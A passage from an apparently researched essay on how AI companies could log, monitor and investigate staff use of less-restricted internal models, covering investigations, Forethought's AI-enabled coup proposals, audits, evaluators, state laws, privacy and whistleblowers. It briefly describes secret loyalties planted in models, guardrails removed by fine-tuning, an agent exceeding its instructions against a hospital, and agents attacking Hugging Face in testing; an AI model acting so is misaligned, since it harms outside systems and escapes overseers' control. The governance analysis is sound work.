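An appointment is stronger evidence than a project that access was justified. A receptionist usually enters the appointment and the patient turns up for it, so a doctor can't easily invent one to justify opening a record out of curiosity. Researchers often write their own project descriptions, so a project would be comparable evidence only if somebody else approved it before the query and the researcher couldn't edit it afterwards.

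An appointment explains access to only one patient's record, whereas a project called "testing cyber capabilities" would explain a request for almost any exploit unless the project description listed the systems the engineer may test.

Even with such a list, a project would be harder to match than an appointment. A computer can check an appointment exactly because the log and the appointments table contain the same patient number. It can also check a person's project and model exactly, but the log doesn't label queries by topic. Software would have to judge whether a request for exploit code falls within the project, and would sometimes be wrong. The company could limit the damage from these errors by using exact matches to decide who may use a model at all and leaving the judgement about topic to the monitor.

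Hospital staff should never browse patient files to see what they find, but an AI researcher who tries an odd question on a new model may be doing their job. The share of queries with no explanation would therefore probably be larger than at Michigan, at least at first. The earlier guess that approved projects might explain 950 of 1,000 false alerts looks optimistic, since basic templates explained only 11% of first accesses at Michigan. Michigan improved on that by connecting more of the records it already had, and an AI company could do the same before asking staff to fill in new forms.

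In an AI company, hospital methods would fit best on the log of who has read staff queries. Like a patient's file, an employee's logged queries belong to an identifiable person who can complain. Each reader has to give a case number, which can explain the access as an appointment does in a hospital, and software can match it exactly.

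## From a flagged query to a consequence: investigations, leaders and the law

The medical centre that caught 444 staff snooping already had a disciplinary policy and applied it to all of them once the trial ended. AI companies have published a good deal about how an alert reaches a reviewer but very little about what happens to the employee afterwards. Anthropic's Risk Reports describe alerts only up to the point where researchers read them. OpenAI's account of its coding monitor ends when the company receives the alert. Both companies presumably have rules on staff misconduct, as most large employers do, but neither account explains who investigates a suspicious query, whether the employee can respond, or what the penalties are.

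### Investigating a credible alert

Suppose a reviewer finds the engineer's request for an exploit against the hospital's scheduling system, and the project records don't explain it. The company should preserve the evidence before anyone speaks to the engineer. An investigator suspends scheduled deletion and copies the engineer's queries, logins and agent transcripts to a store that neither the engineer nor the engineer's manager can access. The investigator also copies the current project description and list of approvals, because a worried colleague could change them.

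The company then has to decide whether the engineer keeps access in the meantime. At the imaginary company with 1,000,000 queries a day, only 8 of the 58 alerts that no project explained were genuine, so suspending everyone behind an unexplained alert could affect up to 50 innocent people a day. Pausing only their access to helpful-only models would do much less damage, since they could carry on with ordinary work and colleagues might not notice. If the query concerned biological weapons, the company should probably pause access immediately and apologise later if necessary.

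Next, the investigator shows the engineer the log entries, asks what the queries were for, and allows time to find supporting documents. EU banks may not ask a trader anything that would reveal a report to the regulator, but AI companies have no equivalent ban for staff queries. An innocent engineer might resolve the case in five minutes, and a guilty one can do little with the warning once the company has secured the records and paused access.

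| What happened | Evidence that would support it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else used the engineer's login | A session from an unfamiliar device, or one during the engineer's flight | Secure the account and look for the intruder |
| The agent went beyond its instructions | A prompt naming a different target, followed by tool calls against the hospital | Clear the engineer and send the transcript to researchers who study the model |
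| The engineer made a mistake | The wrong address pasted from a list, and a session that stops soon afterwards | Explain the rule and fix whatever made the slip easy |
| The engineer had permission that the project records omitted | An email from the hospital, dated before the query, asking for the test | Close the case and correct the records |
| The engineer misused the model | No permission, together with use of the exploit or an attempt to hide the session | Withdraw access, decide on discipline and report the matter outside the company |

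Investigators should not decide a case on missing paperwork alone. Suppose nine in ten honest staff can find proof of permission, and one in ten dishonest staff can produce something that passes for it. Of the 50 innocent alerts, 5 would lack proof, as would about 7 of the 8 genuine ones. If the company dismissed the employees behind all 12, about 5 of them would be innocent. The investigator also needs to know what the engineer did with the answer, and the query log may not record that.

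Withdrawing access requires less evidence than punishing someone. The engineer has no particular right to a helpful-only model, so the company can reasonably withdraw it over unresolved doubts. Dismissal can end a career, so someone other than the engineer's manager should decide on it, using a scale of penalties written before the case arose. The engineer should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. If the company keeps its past decisions on file, a later reviewer can see whether it gave star researchers a quiet warning but dismissed contractors for similar conduct.

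If the engineer used the exploit, the hospital needs to know quickly, and the police may need to know too. The company has a motive to stay quiet, particularly if the hospital hasn't noticed anything, so it should also write the rule on whom to tell before a case arises.

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that the company would search their personal phones. A dispute over a query to a model could easily end the same way, although this case did not concern one. The company would hold the records, apply the rule and judge the result, leaving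 outsiders with two conflicting accounts. An appeal to an independent reviewer who could read the records in confidence would at least test both accounts.

### When the suspect runs the system

The engineer's case is manageable because the people handling it have authority over the engineer. An administrator who runs the log is harder to investigate, but a senior colleague can still cut off the administrator's access within minutes. If internal audit keeps a second copy of the log, the investigator can work from that copy and treat the administrator's version with suspicion.

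A chief executive may set the investigator's pay, choose the company's lawyers and decide what an unclear rule means. A chief executive's queries are also harder to judge. Comparing a query with the sender's job helps when the sender works in payroll, but a chief executive's job covers everything the company does, so a question about a rival's weaknesses or a senator's voting record could easily be part of it. Approvals don't help much either, because the executive is often the person who grants them.

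The company could decide in advance who receives such cases. The software that masks employees' names could recognise executives' accounts and send alerts about them to an outside director and an outside lawyer, so that nobody on the security team would have to decide whether to accuse an executive.

### Forethought's proposals

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, deals with the most extreme version of this problem. It argues that one person or a small group could seize control of a country using AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy. It lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to try. All of its scenarios depend on AI much more capable than any available when it was published.

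Much of the danger it describes would arise inside an AI company. Executives could keep the strongest models to themselves. They could also order an AI workforce to give later models a "secret loyalty", a hidden aim of serving one person. Several of Forethought's proposals therefore concern internal use:

- Companies would log internal use and review patterns of activity alongside each user's role and duties.
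- Staff would reach models without guardrails only through an interface that logs and monitors them, or with the permission of several people. Companies could also avoid training such models at all.
- Sensitive AI research would go ahead by default, but reviewers would later check the logs against each person's official duties. Alternatively, models would refuse to help until several people had signed off. Projects that use more computing power would need more signatures.
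- Different teams would control different stages of development, and security measures would have to hold against the most senior executives. A designated team would test this by trying to reach an unguarded model without permission.
- If a company kept a powerful capability to itself, it would share the logs and transcripts of its use with several trusted outsiders, such as auditors, regulators and politicians from more than one party.

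Checking whether logged queries match a person's job duties would rarely expose an executive. Sharing logs with outsiders would work better, because they don't work for the person who wrote the queries. It would also let many more people see sensitive material, so it makes more sense for the few models that could help someone seize power than for models in everyday office use.

Multi-party permission works only if the signatories can say no. If all of them report to the executive who is asking, three signatures provide little more protection than one. Forethought also points out that technical staff often fine-tune models, or train existing models a little further, and that any such training could remove a model's guardrails. A company that guards its helpful-only models carefully could still overlook one that a researcher made through fine-tuning, so it has to log training jobs as well as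 queries.

An obvious objection to these safeguards is that a small group that writes the rules, employs the people who enforce them and owns the servers can change any that constrain it. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might well remove many of them, but thinks the safeguards would still reduce the risk substantially.

One of its reasons is that leaders can't remove every safeguard alone. A government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company by itself, for example. Forethought accepts that internal company policies are easier to remove than laws, and logging the chief executive's queries is only an internal policy unless a contract or law supports it. Forethought also expects other powerful people to resist losing the ability to see what a leader is doing, and thinks safeguards that slow nobody down will be harder to abolish. This is a good argument for logging that staff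 barely notice, because an executive who wanted to switch it off would have no convenient excuse.

The most persuasive reason, at least for logging, is that many leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. An executive who wants an unrecorded conversation with a company's best model has to order somebody to stop the recording, which takes planning and creates a witness. Forethought's remaining argument is that people who don't know who will be in a position to seize power all have reason to support safeguards. It is weaker because the heads of the leading AI companies already know that they are more likely than most to be in that position.

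A company can also make removal visible. If an outside auditor expects a new hash of the log every hour, the auditor will notice when the hashes stop, whoever gave the order. The auditor then needs to tell someone who can act on it.

### Boards, internal auditors and outside evaluators

Within a company, normally only the board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. A committee of outside directors could receive alerts about executives' queries, hire its own lawyers and see quarterly figures on alerts, cases and penalties. It could then ask, for instance, why no case involving senior staff had ever gone beyond a first conversation.

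The power to dismiss a chief executive can be hard to use, though. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A committee that found something alarming in an executive's queries could face the same pressure, although that dispute was not about logs. Directors also work part-time and depend on others to show them what is happening.

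Internal auditors could carry out investigations. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that checks whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board. Such departments are already standard in banks and listed companies. The paper compares three possible subjects for an audit: the models; the systems around them, including access controls, logging and monitoring; and governance, which includes escalation and the power to override a control.

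Auditing models requires scarce specialists, and the results soon go out of date as new attacks appear. Auditing logs and access controls relies mostly on ordinary IT audit skills. Governance audits cost least and stay valid longest. The checks that matter most for staff queries are therefore among the cheaper ones. An auditor could take twenty closed cases and follow each from alert to decision, then find every change to the logging settings and ask who ordered it.

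Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that anyone currently provides this kind of assurance about AI companies' governance. They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, so that the company can limit who sees its most sensitive information. Giving auditors the logs themselves makes their findings more reliable but creates another way for secrets to leak. Gomez and colleagues also cite earlier work on the difficulty of keeping auditors independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Having the auditor report to the board does not solve this problem if the board itself is not independent of the founder.

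Outside evaluators don't depend on the founder for promotion, and may be able to publish what they find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because serious problems can arise during internal use. It says evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all deployments and how it responds to concerning behaviour. Apollo does this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, which supports the paper's point about internal use.

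Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September the leaders of several AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to the Associated Press, the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by ignoring it.

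Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the thezvi blog, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. If so, the accord, a later and vaguer commitment, may have replaced Altman's stronger promise.

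Evaluators also vary in their independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators opposed evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits that bring their own funding avoid these financial ties but have less money for staff.

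The number of outside reviewers matters because each one, even with employee-level access, can read only about as much as an employee can. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He contrasts METR's team with the resident examiners at large banks, who have decades of practice. He is right that six people will miss a great deal, but they don't have to read everything. They could ask to see how Anthropic handled its last ten alerts about staff and whether any concerned an executive, and even a refusal would be worth publishing.

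So far these arrangements have been meant to assess models and the company's safeguards against them, not the conduct of individual employees. A company would have to add staff cases to the evaluators' remit, which would be easiest now, while nobody in particular is under suspicion.

### What the law requires on internal use

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, and much of the wording is identical. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers, among other things, "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". Those words appear in AGORA's copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in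 the New York bill from the New York State Assembly (2026), and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported, according to the Daily Herald.

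| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | To the state, normally every three months | To the state, normally every three months | To the state, normally every three months |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
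| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Logs of staff queries tied to individuals | Not required | Not required | Not required |

All three laws limit catastrophic risk to a single incident that threatens either to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee's use of an unreleased model to trade shares falls far below those thresholds. The laws do cover expert-level help with a biological weapon, whether a customer or an employee asks for it.

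The definition might not cover the engineer's attack on a hospital, however many people it hurt. It includes cyberattacks that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but an engineer who directed each step would be supervising the model. The laws are better suited to a model that escapes control than to a person who misuses one.

They refer to insiders most clearly when they deal with theft. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". But unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so an employee could sell a stolen model to a competitor and the company would not have to report it under that heading.

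When an incident qualifies, the company has little time to investigate. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once it has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it doesn't yet know who was responsible. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours. A company that can't quickly find out which employee sent a query could still report on time, but with little to tell the authorities.

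The public won't see the summaries on internal use. An analysis published by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and instead had companies send confidential summaries to the state. The three laws also exempt these reports from public records requests. Confidentiality has some benefit, since it lets a company tell a regulator about weaknesses that a thief could exploit.

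Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose a common format for these reports and propose sending most of the information about insider threats only to regulators. They note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a company could start using a model and release it before the next quarterly summary was due.

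The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, a company should describe "how the model has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing and evaluating other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal deployments a company should disclose.

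Commitment 8 of the Code requires companies to assign responsibility for checking that their risk controls work, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, according to Gomez and colleagues. These checks and reports could cover logging, but neither provision requires it. The Act also excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market, so it is debatable whether it covers a model that only staff use.

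These provisions do not require a company to log staff queries, keep them for a set period or attach a name to them. Illinois requires a company to keep the unredacted audit report for five years beyond the model's deployment, but the same section sets no period for keeping the logs that an auditor might want to read.

A company could still accidentally take on a legal duty to log all staff queries by promising to do so in its own framework, which it must follow. In New York, breaking such a promise could cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. All three laws also forbid materially false statements about whether the company follows its framework. If xAI's 2025 claim about logging all internal use had appeared in such a framework, quietly dropping the practice would have been much riskier. But because of these risks, company lawyers will probably advise against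 promising anything so specific.

An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will run the state's law. The office may consider additional reporting requirements, though the law does not mention staff logs as an example.

Illinois offers the most direct route. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* both identify the yearly audit as the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two. The auditor must provide "a detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls and may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. An auditor checking whether the company enforces its rules on internal use could argue that these materials include staff logs. The audits don't begin until 2028, and the company may require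 the auditor to read everything on its premises without taking notes.

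## Objections from privacy and research freedom

An auditor who examined an AI company's staff logs under the Illinois law would learn a good deal about the staff as well as the company's controls. Alongside requests to fix code, the logs could include an employee asking whether a symptom is worth a doctor's appointment, a red-teamer requesting harmful material as part of the job, and someone asking how to report the company to the state. These people have different reasons to object to the log, and a measure that protects one of them can expose another.

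### Private questions at work

Unlike an email archive, a query log holds things people would have told nobody, because asking a model feels more like looking something up than writing to a person. An employee who would never email a colleague about a debt or a miscarriage may describe one to a model over lunch, then add details in response to follow-up questions.

A ban on personal use doesn't settle the privacy objection, at least in Europe. The leading judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bărbulescu was a sales engineer whose employer banned personal use of its computers and had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account for answering customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week, then asked him to explain his personal use of the internet. He replied that he had used the account only for work. The company then produced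 a 45-page transcript of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate, and dismissed him on 1 August.

The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, and in 2016 a smaller panel of the Strasbourg court found no violation of his rights. The Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel, disagreed by eleven votes to six. It ruled that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero", and that the Romanian courts had not properly weighed his privacy against the company's interests. It listed six factors for national courts to consider. The table shows how they apply to his case and to a company that logs every exchange with a helpful-only model.

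| Factor | The Bucharest company | Logging a helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notice in advance | Told staff it would monitor misconduct, but apparently not that it might read their messages | Easy to give when the company grants access |
| Extent of the monitoring | Recorded all his messages in real time and printed them | Full text with no end date, but on one model that few people use |
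| Legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content | Romanian courts mentioned damaged systems, legal liability and trade secrets | The model will help with weapons or hacking |
| Less intrusive methods | Romanian courts did not properly examine any | Names and times alone would not show what anyone asked for, but software can search the text before a person reads it |
| Consequences, and use of the results only for the stated aim | Dismissal, the most severe penalty | Loss of access or dismissal, for security reasons only |
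| Safeguards for the employee | None that stopped the company reading his messages without warning | Case numbers, masked names and an appeal |

The company's reasons would be the hardest part to defend. The court called the risks in the Bucharest case "theoretical", because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed his employer to any of them. An engineer with a clean record could make the same argument about a helpful-only model. The company could answer that the model is dangerous whoever uses it, and that a single reply might cause harm. The court accepted similar reasoning in 2004, when it rejected a Swedish nuclear plant worker's complaint about compulsory drug tests.

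That answer is much weaker for a model that staff use to tidy up their emails. A company that gives the same reason for logging both models on the same terms would therefore have a poor case for its logs of the email model.

The court treated its finding of a violation as sufficient compensation for Bărbulescu's distress and awarded him only €1,365 in costs. An engineer in an AI company's London or Paris office would have to sue in the national courts, which would consider the six factors.

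These rules would still apply to a company that left the text of queries out of its logs. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), Petro Guyvan's phone bills suggested that he had been abroad on days when the attendance register recorded him as at work. His employer asked the phone operator for thirteen months of roaming records from his work phone, which gave countries, times, numbers and durations but no content. The Ukrainian courts held that these were not his personal data. The European Court disagreed, because the records showed where he had been and whom he had contacted, and it found a violation because the Ukrainian courts had not fully applied the Bărbulescu factors. Recording less still counts in an employer's favour, but a list showing that a named engineer used a helpful-only model forty times one night is personal information even if it omits what the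 engineer typed.

The GDPR adds duties for companies with staff in the EU. A company needs a legal basis for the log, and consent is a poor one because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Most companies would rely on their legitimate interests, which they must balance against those of their employees. They must collect no more data than the purpose requires, keep it no longer than necessary, and normally assess the risks in writing before they start systematic monitoring. Health information has stricter protection, and a log of every prompt will contain some even if the company doesn't intend to collect it.

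In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect to represent them, to introduce technology that monitors behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule, from section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so a query log that names staff would almost certainly count. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council is therefore unlikely to stop a company from logging a dangerous model, but it can bargain over who reads the log and when the company deletes it.

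US rules require much less. Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email or internet use to tell new staff in writing, get their acknowledgement and post a notice. Fines start at $500 and reach $3,000 for a third violation. Once an employer has given notice, the law does not limit what data it may collect or how it may use them. California has gone further since 2023 by giving employees of larger companies a right, with exceptions, to see the personal information their employer holds about them.

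Monitoring may also affect people who have nothing to hide. A meta-analysis of electronic monitoring at work by Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022), covering 94 independent samples and 23,461 participants, found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that it was associated with more stress. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that workers had better attitudes where employers monitored more openly and less invasively.

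These results cast doubt on the finding about audits that Charnock and colleagues cite. They are weaker evidence about misuse, which query logs are meant to catch and which warnings sharply reduced in the hospital trial. So an AI company could promise never to use its query log to judge how well people work, and the research suggests it would lose nothing by doing so.

The best reply to the privacy objection is that staff have little reason to ask a less-restricted model about their private lives. Someone who uses one for a few hours a week can accept a complete record of those hours and keep their privacy for the rest of the week. But this reply works only if the company gives staff somewhere else to ask private questions and treats the two kinds of use differently.

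### Research that looks like misuse

Safety researchers have to ask models for harmful content, so a monitor will often flag them, as Anthropic found when it searched its contractors' conversations. Their logs can look more suspicious than those of an employee who is stealing from the company.

If these researchers became cautious, the loss would be hard to see, because a researcher who decides not to try an odd question leaves no record of that decision. The model might then be released with a weakness that the question would have exposed, and nobody would connect the weakness to the unasked question.

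Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for this kind of caution among Wikipedia readers. Penney tracked monthly views of 48 English-language articles on topics related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles had more than 81 million views in that time. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell by nearly 30% after the revelations, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow.

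A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead if views were already rising or falling, so Penney also fitted this equation:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ · time + β₂ · intervention + β₃ · postslope + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the total number of views in month t, β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly growth before June 2013. β₂ is the sudden change that June, β₃ is the change in monthly growth afterwards, and εₜ is the variation the model doesn't explain. Penney ran the analysis again without the article on Hamas, because wars in Gaza had sent many readers to it. Before June 2013, total monthly views of the other 47 articles grew by about 41,000 each month. They then dropped by about 694,000 at once and kept falling by about 26,000 each month. The immediate drop was about 23% of the level the earlier trend would have reached.

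Penney's figures also show that views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell that June, by roughly 15% of their expected level on the same calculation. Fear of surveillance is unlikely to explain most of that decline. If whatever caused it also affected the terrorism articles, the drop specific to them could be closer to 8 percentage points than to 30.

Other results support Penney's reading. Views of the terrorism articles went from growing to declining, whereas the slowdown across the whole site was small enough to be chance. A comparison group of articles on domestic security showed no clear drop once Penney adjusted for the tendency of each month's views to resemble the previous month's. The data can't show whether people who avoided an article found the same information elsewhere, and Penney acknowledges that the study had no true control group.

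Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is below the midpoint of 3, so respondents on average leaned slightly against avoiding the topics, though Penney takes the result as a sign that people may be deterred.

A Wikipedia reader who is idly curious about dirty bombs gains too little to justify even a small risk of official attention. A red-teamer is paid to ask such questions, and has a manager who would notice if the questions stopped. But the red-teamer's log belongs to the organisation that decides on promotions, whereas the government would probably never notice the reader. The red-teamer also can't quietly look elsewhere, because only the company has the model. So logging probably has the least effect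 on assigned work and the most on hunches that no project description mentions.

Suppose 20 researchers each try 50 unassigned prompts a week, and one prompt in 10,000 exposes a serious weakness that nobody would otherwise have found. Over 50 working weeks they would find five. If the log discouraged 8% of those prompts, the company would lose one discovery every two and a half years. If it discouraged 30%, the company would lose three every two years. The larger loss would be hard to justify if the log rarely caught anyone, though perhaps not if it prevented a single theft of a model's weights.

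Researchers probably worry less about the record itself than about what a flag might lead to, and the company controls that. It can approve research on harmful topics in advance, ask the researcher about a flagged query before opening a case, and keep alerts out of personnel files once the researcher has explained them. Written permission and a complete log also put a researcher in a better position if a dangerous answer later leaks.

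This helps less if the researcher studies monitoring itself. Research into how a model might evade a monitor produces queries that look like attempts at evasion. The people reviewing the alerts may also run the system that the research criticises, so somebody else should review those alerts.

### Employees who gather evidence against the company

Suppose an employee suspects that her company's published safety framework describes tests it never ran. She asks the internal model, which can search company documents, for the results behind three claims. Then she asks which state office handles such complaints. A week later the directors receive an anonymous report about the same three claims. Anyone who could search the log by phrase could probably identify her within minutes. A monitor that compares employees' queries with their projects might have flagged her earlier, because collecting documents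 unrelated to her work can look like theft.

SB 53 gives such employees some protection in California. Its whistleblower section, *California § 1107.1* (2025), forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with power to investigate.

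The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. In court, the employee must show that reporting was probably a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

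SB 53's whistleblower section does not mention logs or monitoring, so it does not directly limit how a company uses them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that companies will probably be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, and that the law doesn't explicitly bar them from trying. It also notes that employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but need reasonable cause for their belief to be protected from retaliation. If a log exposed someone who reported in good faith but without reasonable cause, that person would have no retaliation claim under this section.

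Many people who query less-restricted models have even less protection. According to a California Assembly analysis, changes to the bill removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, although contractors do much of the red-teaming. The Institute for Law & AI points out that outside evaluators have no protection either. They are also missing from the list of people to whom an employee can safely report, so an employee who reports a concern to an embedded METR evaluator has probably not made a protected disclosure under this section. The law also does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press.

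California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation. That would not deter the largest developers, though a lawsuit by the employee might. The EU's whistleblower directive goes further by covering contractors and relatives and requiring penalties for breaching the confidentiality of a whistleblower's identity, but it has no specific rule on query logs.

Logs could help either side in a lawsuit. The company might use them to argue that it dismissed the employee for opening documents she had no permission to read. She might ask for the record of who had opened her queries. If a reviewer had opened them the morning after the anonymous report, without a case number, the company would struggle to prove that it dismissed her for reasons unrelated to the report.

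One reply to the objection is that employees can report the company without using its model. A covered employee can call the attorney general's hotline from a personal phone, although the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 requires neither anonymity nor confidentiality in external channels. Gathering evidence from company documents usually leaves traces in other systems, so a query log adds to exposure that already exists. The log may also contain the proof the employee needs, such as agent records showing that the tests never ran.

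A stronger reply would be a written ban on searching staff queries to find the source of a safety report. Internal audit could enforce it by comparing the dates of reports with the record of who read the log. Some people who stole documents would then claim to be whistleblowers, but an outside lawyer could usually identify them by checking where the documents went. Someone who sent them to the attorney general has a claim to protection, unlike someone who sent them to a competitor.

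### What each design costs in detection

Companies have several ways to reduce these harms, and each of them leaves some misuse harder to find.

| Design | Whom it helps | Whom it could harm | Misuse it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only less-restricted models | Staff with private questions | Staff who need a record to clear them | Theft or trading through other models |
| Separate tool for personal use | Staff with private questions | Few people | Confidential material pasted into it |
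| Project registration | Safety researchers | Whistleblowers, whose queries match no project | Misuse that fits a project |
| Reviewers outside the management line | Whistleblowers, and staff with a hostile manager | Staff whose unusual work an outsider misreads | Cases that only a close colleague would recognise |
| Fixed deletion dates | Everyone in the log | Staff or whistleblowers who need old evidence | Anything discovered late |

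Logging only queries to less-restricted models would make the log much smaller. If 2% of the imaginary company's 1,000,000 daily queries went to these models, it would log 20,000 a day. That might be acceptable for weapons and hacking, since the other models would keep their safeguards. But the company would have no record of an employee using an unreleased model with ordinary safeguards to trade shares, an employee having a coding agent summarise secret research, or an ordinary agent deleting other people's work.

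The company could instead decide which sessions to log in full based on what they can reach. It would log the full text when someone used a less-restricted or unreleased model, or when an agent could access sensitive code or machines, but not for ordinary chat. This recovers most of the lost detection and keeps an employee's lunchtime question about a symptom out of the full-text logs. Companies that also search their logs for model misbehavior may want the text of more sessions, but they could store the extra ones without names.

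Giving staff a separate tool for personal use would barely weaken detection of misuse, because the tool would be a public model with the public safeguards. The main risk is that staff paste confidential code into it. AI companies face an unusual difficulty because the obvious tool is their own product, so an employee's private conversations would still be on the employer's servers. The company would need to bar staff from opening colleagues' customer accounts, or pay for a rival's product and accept the greater danger of leaks. A personal tool also helps the company, because "it was a private matter" becomes a weak excuse for an odd query to a helpful-only model.

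Project registration authorizes researchers' queries in advance, which helps protect them from later accusations, but it also authorizes the queries of a malicious insider with the right project. It can also discourage researchers from pursuing hunches if each one requires a form. A company could register a standing project for unplanned exploration and review a large random sample of its queries. If each query had a one-in-five chance of review, a researcher who sent ten harmful queries under that project would have an 89% chance of having at least one examined, and a researcher who sent only one would have a 20% chance. The model would already have answered before any review, so the exploration project shouldn't cover the most dangerous topics.

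Registration makes whistleblowers easier to spot, because their searches match no project. Whistleblowers benefit from reviewers outside the management line, who have less reason to protect the manager or executive under suspicion. But outside reviewers know less about the work and take longer. If a manager could settle each of the company's 58 unexplained daily alerts in two minutes and an outsider needed ten, outside review would take nearly eight more hours a day, or about one more full-time reviewer. Outsiders will also dismiss some improper searches that a close colleague would have caught, unless the rules let them ask managers about the work.

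The harm done by deleting logs depends on how long misuse takes to discover. If discoveries were spread evenly over the two years after the misuse, a company that kept the text of queries for 30 days would still have the relevant text in about 4% of cases, and one that kept it for a year would have it in half. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text for a year for less-restricted and unreleased models and for a month or two for the rest.

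A fixed deletion date protects staff only if nobody can move it to suit the company. An executive who knew a state investigation was coming might find it convenient to let the logs be deleted on schedule, and the employee who suspected that tests were missing would lose her best evidence. The company should therefore suspend deletion of relevant logs as soon as anyone files a safety report, and somebody outside management should confirm that it has done so.
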